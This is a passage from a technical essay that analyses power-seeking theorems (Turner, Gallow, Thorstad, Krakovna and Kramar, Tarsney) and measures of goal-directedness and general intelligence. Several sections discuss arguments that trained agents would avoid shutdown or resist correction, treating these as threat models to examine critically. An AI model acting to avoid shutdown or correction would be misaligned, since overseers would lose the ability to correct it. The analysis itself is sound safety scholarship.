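| 1 left, 1 right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 left, 3 right | 1/4 | 9/10 | 3/4 |

The junction is the same in every row. As with the cubes, the answer changes because someone resets the distribution after changing the description. Right is still optimal with probability 3/4 if the merged room keeps the highest of its three rewards, or if the nine digits all share one reward. Economists face a similar choice when they measure freedom by counting the options on a menu.

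Even with $D$ and the states fixed, moving to the state with more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. POWER depends on average rewards, so large gains under a few goals can outweigh small losses under many.

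### Permuting the rewards

The main theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are meant to avoid relying on one particular $D$. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of reward functions produced by assigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. If the four final states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. $L$ gets the 10 in six of them, and a patient agent goes right in the other 18. The ratio is 3 to 1 for any four different numbers, and ties never give left a majority.

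A distribution $D$ has an orbit too, which consists of the distributions you get by permuting the states. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on $D$, such as the POWER of two states. Then $f_1\ge_{\text{most}}f_2$ means that for every $D$ under consideration,

$$\big|\{D'\in\text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')>f_2(D')\}\big|\;\ge\;\big|\{D'\in\text{orbit}(D): f_1(D')<f_2(D')\}\big|.$$

When does this hold for the POWER of two states $s$ and $s'$? If the agent follows a policy $\pi$ from $s$, its *visit distribution* lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Let $F(s)$ be the set of visit distributions from $s$, treated as functions of $\gamma$, that deterministic policies can produce. Let $F_{\text{nd}}(s)$ contain only those that are strictly better than all the others for some reward function and some discount rate. The condition is that some permutation $\phi$, which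 swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest in place, satisfies

$$\phi\cdot F_{\text{nd}}(s')\subseteq F(s).$$

If $F(s)$ contains an exact copy of every option worth having at $s'$, with the states renamed, then $\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathrm{POWER}_D(s',\gamma)$ for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.

A similar theorem covers which of two actions is optimal more often. It requires that the visit distributions available after action $a$ contain a copy of those available after $a'$. It also requires that the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking one of the two, or an equivalent action, at the state where it chooses. Under these conditions, $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$, in the sense of "most" just defined.

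The copy has to be exact, and at the junction it isn't, because $L$ is one step away while $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are two. Suppose the six states have rewards of 31, 30, 28, 24, 16 and 0, in some order, and $\gamma=1/2$. Going right is then worth the average of the hub's reward and the best reward beyond it. Going left is better in 396 of the 720 ways to assign the rewards, and going right is better in the other 324, because a low reward at the hub reduces the value of going right. Adding a one-step corridor before $L$ restores the symmetry, and the theorem then applies at every discount rate.

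The corridor isn't needed at $\gamma=1$, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The theorem for that case replaces visit distributions with the long-run frequencies of visits to each state. It requires that one set of these frequencies contain a copy of the other, and that neither set share states with any remaining option that could be strictly best. The junction meets this condition, since renaming $L$ as $X$ gives one of the three options on the right.

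### "Most" is a count too

If $D$ treats all states alike, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains only $D$ and the inequality holds for $D$. For any other $D$, the theorem guarantees the inequality only for most relabelled versions of $D$, which may not include $D$ itself.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this gives each orbit the counting measure, although some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others. The base measure is now a uniform count over permutations of a chosen list of states. With nine final states on the left and three on the right, three-quarters of the permutations favour left, by the same argument that earlier favoured right.

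Their version of *Pac-Man* shows how much the result depends on the list of final states. Turning towards a nearby ghost leads straight to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible final states, so most permutations favour staying alive. But a game-over screen in this model records the final position, so dying later, with different pellets left in the maze, counts as a different final state. Merging all the game-over screens would remove the final states that differ only in this way.

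### Agents that don't optimize

An agent doesn't need to find optimal policies for a count like this to work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as a learning algorithm that takes a reward function as input. Call the procedure *$n$-retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if, for each $\theta$, there are $n$ permutations that do the following to every member of its orbit that makes $A$ likelier than $B$:

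1. Each permutation produces a parameter that makes $B$ likelier than $A$.
2. The new parameter is one the procedure allows.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even when they start from different members.

Each parameter that favours $A$ then has $n$ counterparts that favour $B$, none shared with another parameter, so at least $n$ times as many members of the orbit favour $B$. In a simplified *Pac-Man* with three outcomes, suppose death has a utility of 10, a cherry 5 and an apple 0. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes the player choose that fruit, so at least twice as many members of the orbit favour staying alive as favour dying.

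The theorem covers optimal agents, agents that choose at random, and some that learn by trial and error. It doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever its parameter. It also doesn't specify what to permute, and that choice can reverse the result. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with five possible first actions. If rewards attach to actions, at least four times as many permutations favour some other action as favour climbing down the ladder. If rewards attach to later outcomes instead, and every action except climbing down is fatal, most permutations favour climbing down, because only a living player can reach most of the outcomes.

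The strength of the result also depends on what is rewarded and how far the algorithm can explore. If rewards attach to whatever is on the screen after 1000 steps, leaving the first room is favored over staying by a huge factor, because scores, inventories and other rooms produce many more screens. If rewards attach only to the kinds of item the player carries, and the algorithm can explore just three more rooms, the argument relies on swapping the rewards for a key and a sword, which guarantees only that leaving does at least as well as staying. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, isn't retargetable here because it never leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth.

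Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are more retargetable. This seems plausible, since a method that can train an agent for only one task isn't much use. But being able to retarget a system doesn't make every target equally likely.

### From most goals to likely goals

The abstract of Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the result that most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation. It then suggests that, since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Moving from a count of reward functions to this probability requires a distribution over the agents that people will actually build.

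Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* states its distribution explicitly. The paper challenges Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with a wide range of goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent and assumes that the value we expect it to assign is the same for every possible world, that our uncertainty about each value is symmetric around that expected value, and that the values are independent. Given any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either.

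This is consistent with the orbit theorems. A patient agent at the junction has four plans: go left, or go right and then to $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but three of the four begin by going right. Gallow accepts this and finds that random desires favour choices that leave more choices for later, acts that leave less to chance and, at least in many simple cases, keeping one's present desires.

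The bias against chance also affects the switched-off computer example. Suppose a random process sets the digit on the display and the agent can't influence it. Going left is now worth the average of nine independent rewards, which varies less than a single reward and so is less often the highest of the four values. The probability that right is optimal rises to 86%, compared with 25% when the agent chooses the digit. Recording the same nine digits can therefore make right more or less likely to be optimal, depending on whether a random process or the agent sets the digit.

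Gallow doubts that any of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe exit or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and gets the same choice each time it survives, for up to five rounds. It has six possible plans, since it can exit in any of the five rounds or never exit. Five of these plans begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan plays with probability 5/6. Gallow's figure depends on treating survival after one round and survival after two as different worlds, which the agent may value differently. If the only outcomes are life and death, an agent equally likely to prefer either exits at once with probability 1/2.

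In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of the draft, Gallow calls this distribution the most natural choice and asks anyone who objects to propose another. Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, because a goal that favours one outcome will probably favour similar outcomes. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have the same reward half the time and independent rewards otherwise, a patient agent goes right with probability 5/8. If they always have the same reward, the probability is 1/2.

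The philosopher David Thorstad objects to counting permutations at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with their goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim.

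One of his arguments uses a splitting example, which replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. If that prediction is good, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is bad because the agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same, it is hard to see why the original prediction should depend on shutdown being a single state.

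This argument seems right about raw state counts. A defender can reply that we should distinguish only the outcomes an agent is likely to care about separately, but can then no longer claim to need no assumptions about goals.

Thorstad also argues that agents act on the values they have, not on permutations of them. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to permute these values, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training would be similarly unlikely to end up with permuted values. This is also a claim about $D$, and it needs evidence from training as much as the opposite claim does.

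### Letting training choose part of the distribution

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by assuming that the agent learns a reward function from the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". The agent may have learned either goal, so it may run past a coin that someone has moved.

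The theorem concerns an agent that enters a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. It can't reach any state from training from there, so permuting the rewards of the new states never takes a goal out of the set. Suppose the agent can reach $n$ states that it can keep revisiting, and it is patient enough that its discounted visits to each add up to more than one. If shutdown is optimal for a goal, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of these $n$ states makes carrying on optimal. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, or at least 3/4 when $n=3$.

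Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly from the set of goals consistent with training. Such a uniform distribution exists only if the size of rewards is limited. However, their proof works for any distribution that stays the same when new states swap rewards. Training has therefore replaced the uniform count only for the states the agent visited. If the agent learned something that carries over to new states, such as a general willingness to let people switch it off, swapping the reward for shutdown with another changes the distribution.

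Krakovna and Kramar's model also depends on the zero point of rewards. The agent receives the shutdown reward once and nothing afterwards, while in Turner and colleagues' model a final state gives its reward forever. If $L$ is shutdown in this one-off sense, with $\gamma=0.9$ and independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown more than 99.9% of the time. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, shutdown becomes optimal about 95% of the time, because it ends a series of negative rewards. The same subtraction changes no decision at the original junction. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among the assumptions they would like to relax, together with finite state spaces, high patience and the agent learning a goal at all.

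### Which claims survive a change in $D$

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to the critics by making assumptions about agents instead of fixing a reward distribution. An agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function comes from some distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives probability zero to complete indifference. The utilities don't have to be independent or uniformly distributed.

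Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. Tarsney compares these sets in three ways:

- **Inclusion.** One option allows every lottery that the other does, and more. The agent is more likely to choose it than not.
- **Interiority.** One option extends the other's lotteries in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with any goal. The agent chooses it with probability 1.
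- **Permuted inclusion.** One option includes a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes renamed. The agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

The proofs need different assumptions about $D$. If one option includes everything the other allows, its best lottery is at least as good under *every* utility function, so no $D$ can reverse the comparison. $D$ only determines how often the larger option is strictly better. Interiority makes it strictly better for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. But permuted inclusion, like the orbit theorems, needs $D$ to treat outcomes alike.

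Only permuted inclusion holds at the junction, because going right rules out $L$. A $D$ concentrated on agents that want $L$ can therefore reverse every comparison there. If we add a road from the hub to $L$, a patient agent never does worse by going right, whatever $D$ is. The sizes of the effects, including the POWER values and the probability that right is strictly better, still depend on $D$.

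Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival is useful. A living agent can do nothing and, with some idealization, get the same results as if it were dead, so staying alive only adds options. This explanation relies on a coarse list of outcomes that leaves out the agent's choices. Gallow argues that an agent may also care about how an outcome came about, so a full description of the world should record the agent's choices. Reaching $L$ directly and reaching it through the hub are then different outcomes. Neither option includes the other, so only permuted inclusion can hold, and that again requires the assumption about $D$.

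Tarsney agrees that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Without information about an agent's goals, any notion of power that most goals favour will leave some pairs of options unranked. He expects better predictions about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. If an option lets an agent secure any outcome it likes with 99% probability, that option is worth at least 0.99 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, whatever the agent's goal, and few alternatives can match that. But an agent that wants above all to be switched off, and can switch itself off now, would still have no use for such an option.

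## Goal-directedness measured against random behaviour

To measure goal-directedness, you start with behaviour and work out how well a goal explains it, rather than starting with goals and working out how well an agent could do, as you do for POWER. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, you can guess which way a mouse will turn if you suppose it wants cheese, but attributing the same goal to a stone doesn't help you predict anything. To measure how much a goal improves prediction, you need a prediction that doesn't use one, and the usual choice is to treat every action as equally likely.

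### From a utility function to a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* calls its score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The inputs are a policy $\pi$, a utility function $U$ and a causal model, which lists the variables in a situation and how each depends on the others. Some of the variables are marked as decisions. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
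2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system, judged by the average log probability it gives to the system's actions.
3. Subtract the average log probability that a uniformly random policy gives to the same actions.

In symbols, with $\Pi_U$ for the set of policies from step 1 and $|D|$ for the number of options at decision $D$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\ln\pi'(D\mid\text{what is known at }D)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

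The set $\Pi_U$ covers every level of success, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. Taking the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, this policy gives action $d$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta E[U|d]}$, where $\beta$ is called the rationality parameter. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely, and when it is high, the best action is nearly certain.

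Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth $+1$ and no cheese $-1$. The policies in $\Pi_U$ are those that move towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the one that best predicts the mouse does so 80% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta=\ln 2$. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$. The uniform policy's average is $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

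### Two lanes to the cheese

Now suppose that the path to the cheese has two lanes, and that someone records which lane the mouse uses. The model then has three actions, two of which lead to the cheese. If the lanes are on the other path instead, two of the three actions lead away from it. The mouse behaves as before, but its score changes:

| Actions in the model | Random policy gets the cheese | MEG of the 80% mouse | MEG of a mouse that always gets it |
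|---|---|---|---|
| 1 towards, 1 away | 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 towards, 1 away | 2/3 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 1 towards, 2 away | 1/3 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

Each score is the KL divergence of the mouse's success rate from that of the random policy. If the random policy gets the cheese with probability $b$, the 80% mouse scores

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{b}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1-b}.$$

How the mouse divides its trips between the lanes makes no difference. Even if it always uses the left one, the best predictor in $\Pi_U$ splits the probability evenly, because the utility function doesn't distinguish the lanes. The inferred rationality parameter changes from 0.69 to 0.35 when there are two lanes towards the cheese, and to 1.04 when there are two lanes away from it. As with the utilities in the section on code length, a change of base measure looks like a change in how much the mouse cares about the cheese.

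The same reasoning works for any Markov decision process with a known utility function. A policy's divergence from the uniform policy is the maximum possible entropy minus its own entropy, so the most random policy at a given expected utility is also the closest to uniform. MEG is therefore the smallest divergence from random behaviour needed to achieve the system's expected utility. This is very close to Garrabrant's score, but with actions in place of outcomes and the two arguments of the divergence swapped. The mouse's 0.19 nats equal 0.28 bits, the same value that the swapped version gave for raising a success rate from 50% to 80%.

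Two policies with the same expected utility therefore get the same score, however differently they behave. Adding enough lanes towards the cheese can also reverse the order of two policies. With four lanes towards the cheese and one away, a random policy gets the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that also gets it 80% of the time then scores zero, while a mouse that gets it only 60% of the time scores 0.10, because MEG is positive for policies that do worse than random as well as for those that do better. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions a variant that makes the score negative for policies that do worse than random. Under this variant the 60% mouse scores −0.10, and adding lanes can never reverse the order of two policies in the same environment, though it still changes their scores.

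One could also merge actions that have exactly the same effects. But if one lane is slightly muddier than the other, their effects differ and the score falls from 0.19 back to nearly 0.04. A smoother remedy might be to use the action frequencies that achieve channel capacity. With a sensor that registers only whether the mouse reached the cheese, these give a baseline of 1/2 in every row of the table.

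### What MEG does hold fixed

MEG doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, because changing either leaves the same policies in $\Pi_U$. Doubling the utilities only halves the $\beta$ of the best predictor. Scale would matter without the search over $\beta$. If $\beta$ is fixed at 1, doubling the utilities raises the average log probability of a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse appears to want the doubled utility more. For the 80% mouse, the average falls from −0.53 to −0.82.

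MEG is also zero for any utility function whose value the system can't affect, since all policies then do equally well and $\Pi_U$ contains only the uniform policy.

When nobody knows the utility function, you can choose some target variables and take the highest MEG that any utility function over them gives. A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares different targets. Let $S$ be a set of variables that carries all of the decisions' influence on a target $T$, so that once you know $S$, the decisions tell you nothing more about $T$. Then

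$$\mathrm{MEG}_T\le\mathrm{MEG}_S.$$

The proof assigns each value of $S$ the expected utility of $T$ given that value. This new utility function has the same expected value as the old one under every policy, so it leads to the same set of predictors. Therefore, if a system influences next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's state, it must be at least as goal-directed with respect to tomorrow's state as it is with respect to next week's.

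The condition matters here because the cheese moves too, so the mouse's side alone doesn't determine whether it gets the cheese. The 80% mouse ends up on each side half the time, so it scores zero for the side alone. It scores 0.19 for the side together with the cheese's location.

If $T$ is a coarse-graining of $S$, the condition always holds, so merging target outcomes can never raise the score. Merging actions can raise or lower it. For example, merging the two lanes towards the cheese raises the score from 0.04 to 0.19, while merging the two lanes away from the cheese lowers it from 0.46 to 0.19.

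The theorem bears on an objection that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They doubt that any measure can distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Under MEG with an unknown utility function, the more detailed target always scores at least as high, so the measure can't favour the coarser goal. It can only show that the extra detail doesn't improve the prediction.

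### A walk beside a cliff

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Each policy gets one score for this known reward and another for the best-fitting utility function found using a small neural network.

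In one experiment, the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and optimally otherwise. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the known-reward score falls from 2.4 to 0.20 and the best-fit score from 26.1 to 2.9. The two scores probably differ so much because random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward. A much more random policy could earn the same reward by staying away from the cliff, and the known-reward score depends only on the reward earned. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, the known-reward score rises slightly, from 0.001 to 0.008. Since a fully random policy scores zero, the agent may be doing slightly worse than random here.

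The other experiment makes the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, with an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-reward score falls as the goal gets easier, although it rises again from three goal squares to four. The paper's explanation for the fall is that more policies do well at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The best-fit score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than its actual reward function does.

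With one goal square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the known reward did. That score can't be the true maximum if the network can represent the known reward. The search guarantees only a lower bound on the maximum, and here it seems to have missed a better utility function.

### Choosing the target

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists several limits of its measure, the most relevant here being that the score depends on the choice of target variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For example, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that always gives the same 100-token reply would score about 1,082 nats for the goal of writing that reply. Leaving actions out of the target avoids this. One could instead penalize complicated utility functions,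 which requires a measure of simplicity, the subject of the next section.

A system's score is misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody measured. The score can also change when a variable with many values replaces one with only two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore treats MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score indicates a lack of evidence and doesn't show that the system has no goal.

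This also resolves some of Rajcic and Søgaard's puzzle cases. They point out that a mouse looking for cheese in a grid without any is indistinguishable from one wandering at random, and so is a mouse looking for black holes when one will swallow it whichever way it turns. MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right for a measure of evidence. The example of the lanes strengthens their conclusion that such scores describe the fit between a formal model and a system, not an objective property of the system.

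MEG also depends on which states a policy visits, because it averages over them. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore get very different scores if one then enters a maze and the other an empty room.

### Averaging over goals

MEG uses the utility function that fits best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, average over many. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One draws each reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 and then picks an optimal policy for those rewards. The other draws a policy uniformly from all deterministic policies. The goal-directedness of $\pi$ is the ratio of its probabilities,

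$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

There are now two base measures, one over rewards and one over policies, and duplicate actions can affect them differently. In the three-button door controller, two buttons open the door and one closes it. A uniform draw over policies picks each button with probability 1/3. If the open and closed door get independent rewards drawn from the same distribution, open is better half the time, so optimising a random reward picks each opening button with probability 1/4 and the closing button with probability 1/2. Dividing these by 1/3 gives a ratio of 3/4 for each opening button and 3/2 for the closing one. Closing the door thus seems twice as goal-directed as opening it, although the reward distribution treats the two outcomes alike. If each button gets its own independent reward instead, every ratio is 1.

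In larger environments the ratio is hard to compute, so Xu and Rivera estimate it with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train the classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. The classifier's odds are an estimate of $G$. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, where the agent could always choose to stay put. Staying put was the most informative feature. Policies optimal for some reward did it less often, and they also tended to visit states with more exits, as Turner and colleagues' work on POWER would suggest.

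When the environments had no such structure and the transition probabilities were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards looked roughly uniformly distributed, and no policy appeared more than three times. If these environments were the same size, there were about a million possible policies, so we would expect few repeats anyway. But it makes sense that optimizing a random reward in a random world looks much like acting at random.

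Xu and Rivera also think that a uniformly random policy is a poor reference for a highly coherent one. The two are so easy to tell apart that the classifier's probabilities pile up near 0 and 1. They suggest going through an intermediate reference, such as policies optimal for rewards on every state, when measuring policies optimal for rewards on only a few:

$$\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{few rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{few rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{many rewards})}\cdot\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{many rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

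They applied the first factor on the right to language models by analogy. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on one random token per text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also distinguish the two kinds when they were fine-tuned on another set of problems. Sparse feedback therefore changes the activations in a recognizable way, but interpreting that change as goal-directedness relies on the analogy.

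### Changing the world instead of randomizing the agent

The test from *Discovering Agents*, which the airport driver passed earlier, does not require a random policy. If experimenters move most of the cheese from the right to the left and give a mouse time to learn, the mouse passes the test by starting to go left.

Extra lanes don't affect this test, since a mouse that follows the cheese still changes course however finely we describe its route. The test also excludes lucky accidents, such as a rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water, but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. MEG can't distinguish such an accident from goal-directedness from the rock's behaviour alone. If the model includes ten possible sizes and only one blocks the pipe, the rock scores $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for the goal of stopping the water.

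However, the test gives only a yes or no, and the answer depends on the variables in the model. *Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a thermometer. If the model contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, then the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model instead omits whether the reading is correct, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is the thermometer. Each description is reasonable, so a list of the world's decisions and goals will depend on which variables the modeller chose.

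Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is one. Likewise, a trained policy that no longer learns generally fails the test, while the policy together with its training process passes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that the test requires labelling certain variables as mechanisms, the rules by which other variables get their values. Two models with the same causal structure can get different verdicts if only one has these labels.

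### What a language model could have done

An agent may also fail at a task because it can't do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG confuse goal-directedness with performance. For a known utility function this is literally true, since MEG then depends only on the expected utility. They propose to measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

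$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{best}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the model's return on a task, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the return it would get if it fully used its abilities. A model that achieves $R_{\text{best}}$ scores 1, even if that return is low. The measure still uses random behaviour as a baseline, so a model whose return equals that of random behaviour scores 0.

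One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find the best the model could do, Everitt and colleagues first record its errors in a separate task, where it estimates the height of a single block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

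The definition gives a score of zero to an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, but the simulation's baseline stacks two blocks chosen at random. This is a much stronger baseline, since an agent that picked random actions would often build no tower at all. The choice of baseline can change which model scores higher. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall, so that a random pair averages 16 cm. Model A is capable of averaging 17.6 cm but achieves 17.2, while model B is capable of averaging 16.8 cm but achieves 16.5. With random pairs as the baseline, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.63. If the baseline were instead random actions that averaged only 8 cm, A would score 0.96 and B 0.97.

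Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the tower task or on a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the models as well as the tasks.

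The ceiling relies on the models using their abilities more fully on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that also underused its abilities on the small tasks would get a lower ceiling and therefore a higher score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model pursuing another goal would appear to lack goal-directedness.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal behaviour as the reference. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate grids that varied in size and number of walls. It chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. A useless key distracted the model, which picked it up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its suboptimal moves towards it. To tell how much of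 that 75% is due to the key's attraction, you would need to know what share of its suboptimal moves would have gone the same way without a key.

A model can move poorly because it has poor information or because it pursues the goal weakly, so Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's internal representation of the grid. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that look like weak pursuit of the goal may therefore come from errors in the model's map.

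This method also uses a uniform distribution, because the optimal policy that serves as its reference chooses uniformly among equally good moves. One of the measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the model's moves and this policy. If right and down are equally good and the model always goes right, the divergence at that square is 0.31 bits, even though every move the model makes there is optimal.

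## Legg-Hutter intelligence and the universal prior

An agent that does well in one environment may do badly in others, so a measure of general ability has to combine results from many environments and give each one a weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed including every environment that a computer can simulate and giving simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses their score as a formal definition of machine intelligence and calls this weighting "not an arbitrary choice".

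### Reward across all computable environments

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one environment, for instance, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward when it is right. An environment $\mu$ can be any computable rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history, as long as the rewards never add up to more than 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, its intelligence is

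$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen *reference machine*. The reference machine can be any universal computer, meaning one that can run every other computer's programs given a suitable interpreter. The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ form a *universal prior*. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with $K(\mu) = 20$ has 1024 times the weight of one with $K(\mu) = 30$.

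Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all computable environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They also wanted weights that didn't reflect the culture or species of whoever designs the test. They chose to weight environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on this principle. A sensible person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. The test is meant to reward agents that expect simple patterns, so environments with simple patterns get most of the weight.

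The score seems to rank the obvious cases correctly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, scores highest. It starts from the universal prior, updates on everything it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, partly because no program can compute $K$.

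### An interpreter's worth of difference

$K$ depends on the reference machine, but only up to a point. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two reference machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

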